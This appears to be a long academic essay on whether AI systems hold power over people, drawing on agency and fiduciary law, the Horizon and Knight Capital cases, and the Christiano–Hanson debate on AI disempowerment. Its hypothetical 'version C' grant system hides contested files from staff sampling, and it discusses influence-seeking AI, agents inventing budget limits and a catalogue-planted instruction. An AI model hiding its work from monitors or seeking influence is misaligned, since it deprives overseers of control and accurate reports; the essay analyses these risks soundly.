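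A common reply is that a capacity to interfere counts as power only if its owner could use it without serious risk of punishment. A strong stranger on a bus could hit you, but he expects to be arrested if he does. No punishment deters version B, so the only protection from it is whatever checks the city has put in place. This is another reason the condition about control matters so much.

Rivers are fairly easy to exclude as holders of power. Domination is a complaint against other people, and the weather is a misfortune unless somebody has made people vulnerable to it. Delegation gives a clearer test, because a city gave the grant system its authority to decide and nobody gave a river any. Households also have to apply to the system if they want the money.

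A lottery is a harder case for this view. A city could hand out repair grants by drawing names. The draw would matter greatly to the households, it could always come out differently, and nobody would control who won. Yet it seems absurd to say that the lottery would have power over them.

The best answer is that the city controls the odds. It chose to give every applicant the same chance and accepts any result, so a lottery produces no slack. Version A is close to this because the city can estimate its error rate and decide whether to accept it. The city therefore keeps the power even though nobody there picks the unlucky families.

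Version B also gives applicants odds, but the city never chose them. A deserving household that writes badly has an even chance of refusal, while one that writes well is almost never refused. Nobody at the city knows this until staff sort the files by writing quality. Version C makes the odds look better than they are by keeping contested files out of the sample. So if "effective control" means control over the odds, lotteries and version A do not hold power, but B and C may.

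If the staff discover B's habit and decide to keep the system because it is cheap, the odds become the city's choice. B then stops holding power and becomes the city's instrument, even though the program has not changed. This consequence is odd, but agents often lose power without changing themselves. A blackmailer, for example, loses his hold once the secret comes out.

Whether markets have power over people is still disputed. William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as saying that market forces dominate producers, who must make whatever is most profitable or lose their business to somebody who does. No principal delegated this role to the market, and nobody controls the odds of its outcomes. People who think structures can dominate will accept that markets do and won't see this as a problem for their view, while people who agree with Lazar will say that markets distribute serious harms without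 having power over anyone.

### Who answers for an uncontrolled system

The accountability objection is more practical. Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because that can shift blame for what the models do away from the people who made them. They say earlier critics of actor-network theory raised a similar worry, that crediting objects with agency might deflect attention from human responsibility.

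Part of the reply is that an agent can hold power without deserving blame. Lazar separates the agency needed for power from moral agency, so he can say that a chatbot has power over its users without saying it deserves blame. A finding that nobody controls the grant system is also, on its face, a criticism of the city.

But his conditions create a difficulty, because they would let officials give up power through neglect. He writes that if the people who deploy a system have effective control over it, the power is theirs. A city that stops sampling files gives up that control, so by the same reasoning it also gives up power to the system.

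One can accept this and still hold the city responsible. A driver who falls asleep has no control over his car, and we blame him for letting that happen. The city also keeps the power to end the scheme, so it has lost control only over what happens to individual files.

The comparison works less well if nobody was ever in control. The driver was once awake, but a city may buy a system whose behavior neither it nor the seller ever understood. In that case, the city never had control over how the system treats badly written applications, so it didn't lose any. The city can still be at fault for putting such a system in charge of people's applications, but that is a different fault, and the council may have made that decision years before the household applied.

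## How the law treats powers held without an interest

Trustees control property but must use it for someone else's benefit. Suppose a woman leaves $400,000 in trust for her six-year-old nephew and names a neighbour as trustee. The neighbour legally owns the money and decides whether to buy shares or a flat with it. If the will allows, she also decides how much to spend on the boy's schooling. She may not keep any of the money beyond an agreed fee.

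English judges enforced this strictly as early as 1726, in *Keech v Sandford*. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand it over, along with the profits, even though the child could not have obtained the lease. Such rules make sense only if trustees have power they could misuse.

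In this part of the law, an interest is a right to benefit. The neighbour can lack an interest and still be self-interested, because she may want to spend the money on herself. Lawyers say she holds the power because of what she is allowed to decide, regardless of what she wants or who benefits.

### Miller's account of fiduciary power

Trustees, lawyers, company directors and guardians are all fiduciaries, people who must act loyally for somebody else. The legal theorist Paul Miller reports in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (2024) that leading scholars have claimed nobody can define what these relationships have in common. He thinks the common element is power, and in *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability* (2011) he describes a fiduciary as someone who exercises discretionary power over another person's practical interests.

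Miller argues in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* that fiduciary power is a form of authority derived from the legal capacity of the beneficiary or of a benefactor. The aunt could have invested or spent her money as she liked, and her will passes part of that capacity to the neighbour. The nephew then has an exclusive claim on how the neighbour uses it, which the duty of loyalty protects. So the neighbour holds the power, although it came from the aunt and exists for the nephew. If Miller is right, a system's power over people need not belong to the city just because the city granted it and was supposed to benefit from it.

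The neighbour would commit a breach of trust by giving the nephew's money to flood relief, even though, like the selfless charity accountant, she would gain nothing. In *Vatcher v Paull* (1915), Lord Parker explained that a "fraud on a power" need not involve dishonesty, because the holder need only have used the power for a purpose outside its terms. Version C of the grant system, which hides contested files, comes close to this, but Version A has no purpose.

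Miller's definition, as it stands, excludes software because it covers only one person's power over another. But in *Guerin v Canada* (1984), Justice Dickson wrote that fiduciary duties arise from the nature of the relationship, not the category of actor. On that reasoning, the grant system's discretion over the city's money looks rather like a fiduciary's. This reasoning doesn't extend to its power over applicants, because neither the system nor a human clerk acts on their behalf. Fiduciary law protects the person for whom decisions are made, who is usually not the applicant.

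### Authority that the principal can take back

An ordinary agent's power is easier to revoke than a trustee's. Someone who asks a friend to sell her car can change her mind before the sale, and his authority ends once he has notice. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's statement of the common law, this is true even if she promised not to change her mind, though she may owe him compensation for breaking the promise.

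The exception is a "power coupled with an interest". In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), the US Supreme Court had to decide what that phrase means. Hunt had lent Rousmanier $2,150, and Rousmanier had offered a mortgage on his share of a ship. On a lawyer's advice, Hunt instead accepted a power of attorney that allowed him to sell the share if Rousmanier did not repay. (A second power covered another ship.) Rousmanier repaid $200 and then died insolvent.

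Chief Justice Marshall held that Rousmanier, while alive, could not have revoked Hunt's power to sell the ship, because it secured a debt. The power still ended when Rousmanier died, since an agent acts in his principal's name and nobody can act in the name of a dead man. To survive, the power had to come with an interest in the ship itself. Hunt had an interest only in the proceeds of a sale, though a mortgage would have given him one in the ship.

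Marshall added an example that fits trustees. If someone receives title to land with a power to sell it for another person's benefit, the power survives the giver's death, although the holder does not gain from using it. For Marshall, then, the holder had to own part of the property for the power to survive, but did not have to gain from it.

Later rules depend less on title. The Restatement's "power given as security" protects a title or secures the performance of a duty, and it may benefit the holder or a third person. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder can give somebody an irrevocable proxy to vote her shares. The proxy must state that it is irrevocable, and it remains so only while it is coupled with a sufficient interest. That interest can be in the company generally. In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted a chief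 executive's interest in his own position.

| Holder of the power | Owns the property? | Has a right to benefit? | Can the person who gave the power take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend selling a car | No | No | Yes |
| Hunt, with his power of attorney | No | Yes, to repayment | No, but it ended at the giver's death |
| Trustee of an irrevocable trust | Yes | No | No, though a court can remove her |
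| Chief executive with a Delaware proxy | Not necessarily | Yes, through his position | No, while the interest lasts |
| AI grant system | No | No | Yes |

The trustee's row shows that a holder can have an irrevocable power without a stake of her own. But whenever the giver cannot revoke a power, revoking it would deprive someone else of something they have a right to. Hunt would have lost his security, and the nephew would lose his inheritance. When the car's owner changes her mind, her friend loses nothing he was entitled to, so nobody has a claim that would stop her from revoking his power. A delegate with no title and no stake, who acts only for the principal, therefore holds a power that the principal can take back.

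The friend still has power until she does. If she set no minimum price and he sells the car on Tuesday for half its value, an honest buyer can normally keep it.

### A delegate that cannot own anything

An AI system fits this rule easily. It cannot own a ship, lend money or inherit, so it cannot acquire the kind of interest that would prevent its principal from revoking its authority. Version C's aim of keeping its count of reversals low makes no difference, because no court would recognise a right to a low count. Hunt wanted his money back, but that did not give him an interest in the ship.

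But the system can exercise a power that is irrevocable because of somebody else's interest. Suppose the founder of a Delaware company owns 60% of its shares. She borrows from a bank and gives it an irrevocable proxy to vote them until she repays. The bank lets an AI system choose how to vote. The bank can replace the system whenever it likes, but the founder has no authority to dismiss it, even though it controls the votes in her own company. The bank is the legal holder of the proxy, so the founder knows whom to sue, but if nobody at the bank reads the motions, knowing this does little to help her predict the next vote.

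A company could also provide the missing ownership. Gervais and Nay write in *The Phantom Agent* that the laws of several American states allow AI systems to operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight. Such a company can own ships, lend money and take a proxy. The company would have the interest while the system made the choices. Normally the company's owners could still remove the system, so the difficult case is a company without owners. Lawyers dispute whether state law would let such a company continue to exist.

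The analogy therefore holds for a system that works directly for its principal, but it weakens when people or companies with their own interests stand between the system and those its decisions affect.

### Where legal scholars place AI systems

Agency law's treatment of discretion fits AI systems well. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent has to decide what to sell, to whom and how, as a human agent would. The Restatement requires human agents to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and Kolt thinks AI agents will need similar interpretive rules.

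Agency law fits AI systems poorly in other places. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, a term that includes companies, governments and anything else with the capacity to have rights and obligations. AI systems have no such capacity. One comment in the Restatement says a principal's control is incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands." The comment doesn't account for a system like Version A, which executes commands mindlessly and gets 300 of them wrong.

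Kolt also doubts that fines or prison would deter AI agents, which do not by default value money or freedom. Developers could perhaps make them value money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Principals can still end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority, though Kolt warns that this may be costly or meet resistance.

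Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest, but denies that this makes them loyal. Profit-seeking private companies develop the most advanced agents, and an agent might use its user's confidential information to create marketing content or train new models. A rule against self-dealing would not cover such use, but the duty of loyalty also forbids agents to use a principal's information for someone else's purposes.

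Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, reach a similar conclusion because an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and they argue that current systems built on language models cannot. The people who deploy these systems can still be liable, either for choosing or supervising a system carelessly or, vicariously, for what it does.

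In deciding vicarious liability, courts look at how much control the principal exercised. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs at work but usually not for an independent contractor's. A city that never checked its software could therefore try to argue that the software was like a contractor. Courts have good reason to reject this argument, because a victim can sue a contractor but not software. Gervais and Nay also read agency law as generally placing more of the risk on a principal who delegates more discretion.

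Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a different problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules make liability depend on intent, so if AI programs intend nothing, people could escape those rules by letting a program act for them. As Gervais and Nay report, Ayres and Balkin describe two strategies the law already uses for actors without intentions. Courts can ascribe an intention to the actor, or they can ask whether its behaviour met a standard such as reasonableness. For example, a court could ask whether a company took reasonable care to stop its chatbot from inventing crimes and attributing them to real people, without asking whether the chatbot meant any harm.

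Gervais and Nay think that those who deny AI can have intentions, among whom they count Ayres and Balkin, underestimate how far legal intent already departs from mental states. They treat intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and an AI system as a "non-personal agent" whose conduct may count as intentional for a particular legal purpose while a human or corporate principal answers for it. American statutes on electronic contracts already work this way. A firm's software can bind the firm to a contract that no human reviewed, because the firm decided to deploy it.

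Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that AI conduct can look intentional in the way courts care about. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working server while files became corrupted and permissions failed. It sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times and always reached agreement, sometimes by inventing budget limits that nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay infer that firms that deploy such agents should expect this behaviour and be held responsible for it. This inference does not depend on the agents having aims, since a firm can foresee habitual behaviour as well as it can foresee purposeful behaviour.

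One reply to the objection that attributing conduct to an AI system makes it a person in all but name is to treat legal status, the attribution of conduct and the governance of risk as separate layers. A finding in one layer doesn't carry over to the others, so a court can treat a system's conduct as significant without giving it any capacity to sue, make contracts or hold property.

### Who answers and who decides

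Attribution solves a practical problem, but it does not identify who had power over the applicants. Suppose a court attributes every refusal in the grant scheme to the city, including those made by all three versions of the system and by the clerk who rejected thick files unread. Most people would still say the clerk held power. If attributing his refusals to the city doesn't show that he had none, attributing version C's refusals to the city doesn't show that C had none either.

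Gervais and Nay's comparison with animals supports the same point. The keeper of a dog known to bite is liable when it bites again, but this doesn't imply that the keeper chose the victim. Liability depends on who should bear the loss and who could have prevented it. Lazar's condition that no other agent has effective control depends on what the city could do at the time, and a court can hold the city liable without deciding that.

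Sometimes, though, courts do have to determine who made a decision. An agent normally may not delegate its authority without the principal's consent. If a council authorises its housing office to judge applications and the office lets a system do it, the office has either used a tool or delegated a decision it had no right to delegate. A judge cannot determine which of these happened just by holding the city responsible for the result.

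The Federal Court of Australia faced a similar question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A letter generated from a computer template had appeared to release a taxpayer from some interest charges. By two to one, the judges held that the letter did not bind the tax office, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. The dissenting judge thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation. Under the majority's reasoning, the city's refusal letters in version B might not record a decision by anyone.

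Legislatures can avoid this result. Australia's Migration Act treats a decision made by an approved computer program as the minister's own, so the minister must defend it in court even if the minister has never heard of the applicant.

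## Divergence from the principal, and whether the system gains what the principal loses

It is doubtful that divergence, a gap between what a delegate does and what its principal wanted, shows who holds power. It is also doubtful that a system gains whatever power its principal loses. People readily assume both. While a system does what a city wants, the power seems to be the city's, and when the system starts doing something else, they say that the city has lost power to it. A court can make a minister answer for a computer's decision without asking whose wishes the decision followed.

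### Whose wishes the outcome follows

Changing one party at a time is a better test than counting disagreements, because two parties can agree by luck. The first step is to change what the principal wants, keep the system as it is, and see whether the outcome changes to match. The second is to change what the system favours or habitually does while the principal's wishes stay the same. The outcome may follow the principal, the system, both or neither.

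This tracking test should hold fixed how the system responds to instructions, while letting the principal give new ones. A printed table of points doesn't change by itself when the council changes its mind, but the council can print new numbers before the next letters go out.

The city has never said how to weigh a leaking roof against dangerous wiring. Suppose it now decides that wiring comes first, and that this gives 1,000 more households a claim to a grant. Version A, which misreads files at random, wrongly refuses 5% of deserving households, so it approves 950 of the 1,000. Version B, which marks down badly written applications, wrongly refuses half of the deserving households that write badly. If a tenth of the 1,000 write badly, the same share as among deserving households generally, B also approves 950, so both systems follow the city's decision on wiring closely.

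The two versions differ on writing. Suppose the council decides to put households that struggle with forms first, but B's habit survives the new instruction. B still refuses half of the deserving households in that group. If training had given it a different habit, it would refuse different people, whatever the council wanted, so on this question the outcome depends on B. Version A has no such habit. If the city ran all 6,000 deserving files through A twice, about 570 would get a different answer the second time, but only by chance.

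Version C aims to keep reversals low, so it hides contested files and moves them whenever staff sample the pile they are in. Even if the city becomes keener to see those files, staff see them only briefly. If C aimed to close files quickly instead, it would have no reason to hide them. What staff see therefore depends on C's aim rather than on what the city wants them to see.

The test's result can differ from one question to the next, so a system can be the city's instrument on questions about wiring but more than an instrument on questions about writing. People divide power this way too. A secretary who keeps a minister's diary may decide who gets a meeting but have no say over policy.

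### Horizon and the Post Office

A system can depart from its principal's wishes without holding power, as the UK Post Office's accounting software did. The Post Office began installing the software, called Horizon and supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in about September 1999. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, had to use it.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that Horizon sometimes showed false losses in a branch's accounts. Some Fujitsu employees knew this before installation began. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known that the first version could go wrong, yet the Post Office in effect maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

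The Post Office demanded that postmasters repay the missing money and suspended thousands of them. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, it also prosecuted postmasters and others in England and Wales, using Horizon's data to prove the losses. Public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, and that at least 50 to 60 more were prosecuted but not convicted. Families attribute at least 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The inquiry could not establish this link but regards it as a real possibility. In 2025 the inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation and expected more. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026.

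Nobody at the Post Office had asked for false shortfalls, so the software diverged from what its principal wanted. Its errors determined which postmasters were accused, but the Post Office determined what happened to them. A postmaster whose accounts showed a loss that never happened would not have been accused if the software had been correct. Even with the error, she might have lost no more than an afternoon if the Post Office had wanted to find out whether the money was really missing.

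According to the inquiry, the Post Office reinstated some suspended postmasters, usually after they accepted liability for the shortfall. It ended the contracts of others without prosecuting them, and it took others to court. The same kind of error led to a debt, a lost business or a prison sentence, depending on how people responded to it.

This may not be a clean case of divergence, because postmasters complained almost as soon as Horizon arrived and the Post Office still relied on the data for years. To that extent the errors became the Post Office's own choice, as B's odds would become the city's. But this makes it even harder to say that power passed to the software. The Post Office lost accurate accounts, but it also gained a claim on money that had never gone missing.

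Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that investigators have more than 50 persons of interest.

Horizon only reported shortfalls, and people decided what to do about them, whereas the grant system sends refusals itself. The Horizon case therefore shows that divergence is not enough for power when people decide how to act on a system's output. Version A is a better example of a system that acts directly, since it departs from the city's wishes 300 times a year, a rate the city can estimate and accept.

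### Three viziers

Perhaps a delegate can hold power only if it diverges from its principal. To test this, imagine a king who leaves the government to his vizier and no longer reads the accounts. The vizier always does what the king would have chosen. They could agree for several reasons.

| Vizier | If the king came to want something else | If the vizier came to want something else |
|---|---|---|
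| Loyal, and does whatever the king wants | Policy would change | Policy would change |
| Like-minded, and does as he pleases | Policy would stay the same | Policy would change |
| Persuasive, and talks the king round | The vizier would talk him back | Policy would change, and so would the king's wishes |

The vizier who shares the king's preferences holds power. The king gets the canals he wants because his vizier happens to like canals, so the king is lucky, in Brian Barry's terms.

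A machine can be like-minded in this sense. The system described earlier learned to approve clear writing because a charity had helped the worst-housed families with their forms. If the charity had helped every deserving family and nobody else, the system would have agreed with the caseworkers every time. It would still have been basing its approvals on the writing, and the city would have found out only when the charity closed.

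Persuasion is a problem for the tracking test because the test assumes that the principal's wishes vary independently of the delegate. Bales notes, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, that one can exercise power by shaping what people want and believe, and that AI systems might influence civilisation in this way. If a city council sets its priorities each year after reading its grant system's report on which repairs matter most, the system's decisions may match the council's wishes because those wishes came from the system. The test therefore also has to include changing the system to see whether the council's wishes change.

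The loyal vizier is the hardest case. Like the kindly master who never interferes, he could change his mind, but an obedient machine may be unable to. Such a machine would change only if somebody retrained it or its circumstances changed, and the city might be able to watch for both.

The other two viziers show that divergence is not necessary for holding power. If the like-minded one quarrelled with the king over a palace, the king would learn how little his own wishes had counted, but the vizier would gain no power that he didn't already have.

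### Whether lost power has to go somewhere

If the city can no longer choose which files its staff see, it does not follow that version C now has the power the city lost.

Bales asks the reverse question, whether AI systems that gain power must take it from people. He answers that it depends on the kind of power. If one party has illegitimate power over another, which he calls domination, someone must lose. But one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and her patients may be able to do more too.

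The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and similar resources help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek power in the sense of being able to do things. Bales points out that concluding directly from this that humans would lose power switches to another meaning of the word.

A principal's loss does not imply a gain for the system. If a fire destroyed the city's archive, the staff would lose the power to check old decisions, and no one would gain it. Money does not always move from principal to delegate either. If a grant is worth $6,000, version A's 300 wrong refusals cost the households $1.8 million, which stays with the city. When a manufacturer's purchasing agent followed an instruction hidden in a vendor's catalogue, the vendor got the overpayment.

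### What Christiano feared

The best-known dispute about what AI systems stand to gain began with *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019). It describes two ways people could lose control of the future without a sudden attack by a malicious machine.

In one scenario, it becomes much easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. For a while people will notice the difference and improve their measures. Eventually that work will become too complicated for them, and they will hand it to systems that pursue easily measured goals of their own. Police forces might then hide their failures and suppress complaints, much as version C hides its files. People might go on getting richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

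The other concern is that training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers keep whichever systems score well in training, and a system that sought influence would score well because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. They might be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and the goal developers intend is a much narrower target. But training changes a system gradually, so it may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

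These stories differ on where the power goes. In one, influence-seeking systems gain the power that people lose. In the story about proxies, people lose control over society's direction to a huge number of programs pursuing simple targets, none of which needs to seek that control. Christiano saw no clear line between a proxy that has broken down and a system that was never pursuing the proxy, so it might be hard to tell which story was happening.

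### Hanson's objection and the reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about delegation. He took Christiano to be predicting an enormous increase in agency rents (what delegates gain beyond what they need to do the job) and in the other losses from delegating. Hanson thought it more plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the work done.

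Suppose that a task is worth 100 and the principal loses 20 of it to rents and other failures, which leaves her 80. If better delegates double the value of the work and she loses the same share, she keeps 160. She ends up worse off than before only if she loses more than 60% of the total, or more than 92% if the value grows tenfold.

Hanson acknowledged that many things make delegation harder, such as hidden information, noisy results and delegates who can coordinate easily. But he knew of no finding that smarter delegates cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational delegates and still produce modest rents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that choosing more capable people would leave the child worse off.

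That is a good argument about the child's prosperity, but it doesn't settle who holds power. A brilliant regent might make her the richest monarch her country has ever had without letting her make any of the decisions.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered Hanson in 2020, after asking Christiano what he had meant. Christiano told them that his story did not need unusually high rents, because AI systems would collect ordinary ones that added up over time to more influence over the future than humans have. The worst harm would come later, outside the delegated work. If an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, he is much worse off, but her agency rent is unchanged.

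Ordinary gains can have this effect if they compound. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AI systems own 1%, and people's wealth grows by 2% a year while the systems' grows by 10%. After about 61 years the systems own half of all wealth, although people are more than three times as rich as they were at the start.

Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the existing models could settle the matter. Despite an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the delegate. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take and that courts will enforce the contract. If hardly anyone has modelled a weak principal with a strong delegate, it means little that nobody has found this combination dangerous. They still thought new models could help estimate the rents AI systems might collect.

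Hanson replied in the comments that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents. He had said that the burden of argument falls on people who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their delegates could do, so economists would have good reason to include this in their models if leaving it out made them miss much. He also complained that critics can accuse any theory in any field of resting on unproven assumptions.

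This last point is a fair reply to a general complaint about economics, but a weaker one to Carlier and Davidson, who named an assumption that matters to Hanson's own example. His child monarch is a principal who reasons less well than the people she appoints, a case economists have rarely modelled.

Hanson and Christiano disagreed less about who would end up with the gains than their argument suggests. Both thought that AI systems could become rich only by earning more than the minimum. Hanson compared the position of AI systems with slavery, in which owners took most of what enslaved people earned above subsistence, and thought that most of the wealth from AI could likewise go to the owners of capital. Similarly, if a city buys its grant system from a company, some of what the city loses may go to the company.

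### Systems that keep nothing

Version A has no aim that money or computing power would help it reach, so there is nothing it could take as a rent.

Even a system with a use for resources may be unable to keep them. If its operators switch it off after each task, it loses whatever it gained unless it has stored the gain somewhere, such as in an account or a file that a later run will read. Carlier and Davidson noted that this could stop some systems from carrying rents from one task to the next. They also suggested that extra computing power might take the place of wages for AI systems, which assumes that the system values computing power and can keep it.

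Version C could gain something even if the city switched it off every night. Because staff find fewer errors when it hides contested files, the city might well start checking 100 files a year instead of 200. Later runs would then have more room to act unobserved, even if earlier ones had saved no data. The gain would come from a change in the city's own rules, and C would benefit only in that its aim had become easier to reach.

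How much people stand to lose also depends on how far a system's aims extend. Bales contrasts an AI system that must advise on a single share trade within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, without limit. The first has little reason to seek power, but the second might treat even slight human interference as a threat, or take resources that people need to live.

Bales adds conditions for AI systems to use their power to dominate people. The systems must be strong enough to control people, yet not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human resistance harmless. Force must also serve them better than trade, and nations often find that it doesn't. He thinks the case for radical human disempowerment is strong given its extreme assumptions, but finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

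He also describes a loss of power that involves hardly any domination. Humans might keep the Earth and run a flourishing society there while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, leaving humans with almost no say in what became of civilisation as a whole. It is debatable whether they would have lost anything, since they have no power over the galaxy now.

### Rule by nobody

People may also lose power without anyone gaining it. John Dewey remarked that a tool can become a master because "man has not" a will, and on his account only the people change.

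Hannah Arendt described a similar condition in *On Violence* (1970), where she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which no one can be held to account. She still considered it a form of rule, "a tyranny without a tyrant" in which everyone is equally powerless. This fits her view that power belongs to people acting together and vanishes when they disperse, so citizens can lose power that no official gains.

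The Horizon case shows the risk of using this description too quickly. The inquiry found that particular people had known about the errors, and it condemned the behaviour of individuals as well as of the Post Office and Fujitsu, even though a postmaster who spent years complaining about false shortfalls might well have felt that nobody was in charge.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the idea to whole societies. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes on wages, and for soldiers and officials, has a practical reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI systems do more of this work, that reason weakens, even if elections continue. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and each replacement may look sensible to the employer who makes it. The effects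 can also spread, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

A critic could answer that the people who own the companies and run the governments would hold the power in such a society. Under the tracking test, the cabinet holds power if policy would change when the cabinet changed its mind, even if few others have any. But the cabinet might be unable to change anything because a country that slowed its automation would fall behind its rivals. If no company or foreign government could change the policy by itself either, "rule by nobody" would be an accurate description.

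The tracking test does not work when the principal has no preference to track. Before the city decided that wiring should come before roofs, the grant system was already weighing one against the other in 10,000 applications a year. It could not have diverged from the city on that question, because the city had not yet formed a view.

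## Revocability on paper and in practice

Hawkins and colleagues hold that a principal must be able to take authority back. If so, a grant that nobody can withdraw is not a delegation. It seems natural to call it a transfer, like the aunt's will that permanently put her nephew's money in a neighbour's hands. On this reasoning, the city holds the power over repair grants until it can no longer dismiss its grant system, at which point the system gains it.

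But "able to take it back" can mean having the right to do so or having the practical means. A council may have a contractual right to stop using the system but no practical way to do so before the next batch of letters goes out. A cleaner with a key to the server room can unplug the machine but has no right to.

### Who knows enough to overrule

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and a delegate choose among projects, some of them so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each may or may not find out which projects are good. If the principal finds out, she chooses. If only the delegate finds out, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because it is probably better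 than nothing and she doesn't know which project would be better. She still has the formal authority to refuse, but he has real authority over the choice.

The city is in the same position with the files it doesn't read. It may overturn any refusal. But if 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants deserve a grant, and the system wrongly refuses 300 of them along with the 4,000 who don't, 93% of its 4,300 refusals are correct. Overturning them without reading the files would be foolish, so the city lets them stand. The system therefore has real authority over the 9,800 files that nobody checks, although the city keeps formal authority over them.

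Aghion and Tirole's delegate has preferences about the projects, but he gets real authority from what he knows. His preferences matter in another way. A delegate who expects his principal to overrule him has less reason to find anything out, so supervision can leave both of them ignorant. Suppose he gains 10 whenever his own choice goes through, and that finding out with probability $e$ costs him $5e^2$ in effort. If the principal finds out with probability $E$, his best choice is $e = 1 - E$. The chance that at least one of them knows which project is good is then

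$$E + (1-E)e.$$

A machine that reads every file equally well whether or not anyone checks its work keeps the same $e$, here 98%.

| Principal's chance of knowing | Someone knows, with the human delegate | Someone knows, with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 98% |
| 25% | 81% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% |

A principal may have a good reason to leave a human delegate alone, or even to promise never to overrule him, because this can encourage him to try harder. That reason disappears when the delegate has no stake in the decision. A city that doesn't check its grant system saves money on review, but it can't claim to be encouraging the system to try harder.

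The city needs much less knowledge to dismiss the whole system than to correct one file. It can therefore have almost no real authority over individual decisions and still have plenty over whether the system keeps making them, provided it can act in time.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

To withdraw authority in practice, a firm has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop it, stop it, and then manage without the delegate. It can fail at any of these steps and still have the right to withdraw.

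*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a trading failure on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. The firm used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician installing a new program missed one of the router's eight servers, and an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 started running there. Knight had since moved the function that told the old program when an order was complete, so the program kept buying and selling after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

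Knight could have noticed the error before the market opened at 9.30, because an internal system had been sending staff e-mails mentioning it since 8.01, 97 in all. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the router would have passed the limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders.

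The decision was harder than it should have been because Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without it, they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. One attempt to fix the problem made it worse, because removing the new program from the seven servers where it was working correctly caused those servers to run the old program too.

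If harm builds up at a steady rate $r$, then the harm done before a withdrawal takes effect is

$$r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}).$$

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If it had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million at that rate, though the actual loss would have depended on the prices at which it got rid of the unwanted shares.

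Knight had the right all morning to switch the router off. If delegation required a practical ability to withdraw, the router would have been Knight's delegate at 9.29, not its delegate at 9.31, and its delegate again at about 10.15. It is better to identify the principal by who has the right to withdraw, and to use the practical ability to withdraw as a measure of how much the principal controls at a given moment.

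The same calculation for the grant system uses months instead of minutes. If staff spread their 200 checks over the year, they will find a wrong refusal by version B, which marks down badly written applications, about once every two months. If it takes three to make them suspicious, they will need six months on average. Suppose the council then needs three months to reach a decision and the supplier needs one to remove the system. At 25 wrong refusals a month, 250 households will have lost their grants by then. Doubling the sample would spare about 75 of them but require staff to read 200 more files. Letting one official suspend the system without waiting for the council would also spare about 75, with almost no extra work.

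### What it costs to do without

After the system stops, the city still has 10,000 applications to decide. Suppose it let its caseworkers go when it adopted the system. Recruiting and training new ones would cost a one-time $900,000, and employing them would cost $600,000 a year more than the system does. Averaged over three years, the extra cost is $900,000 a year.

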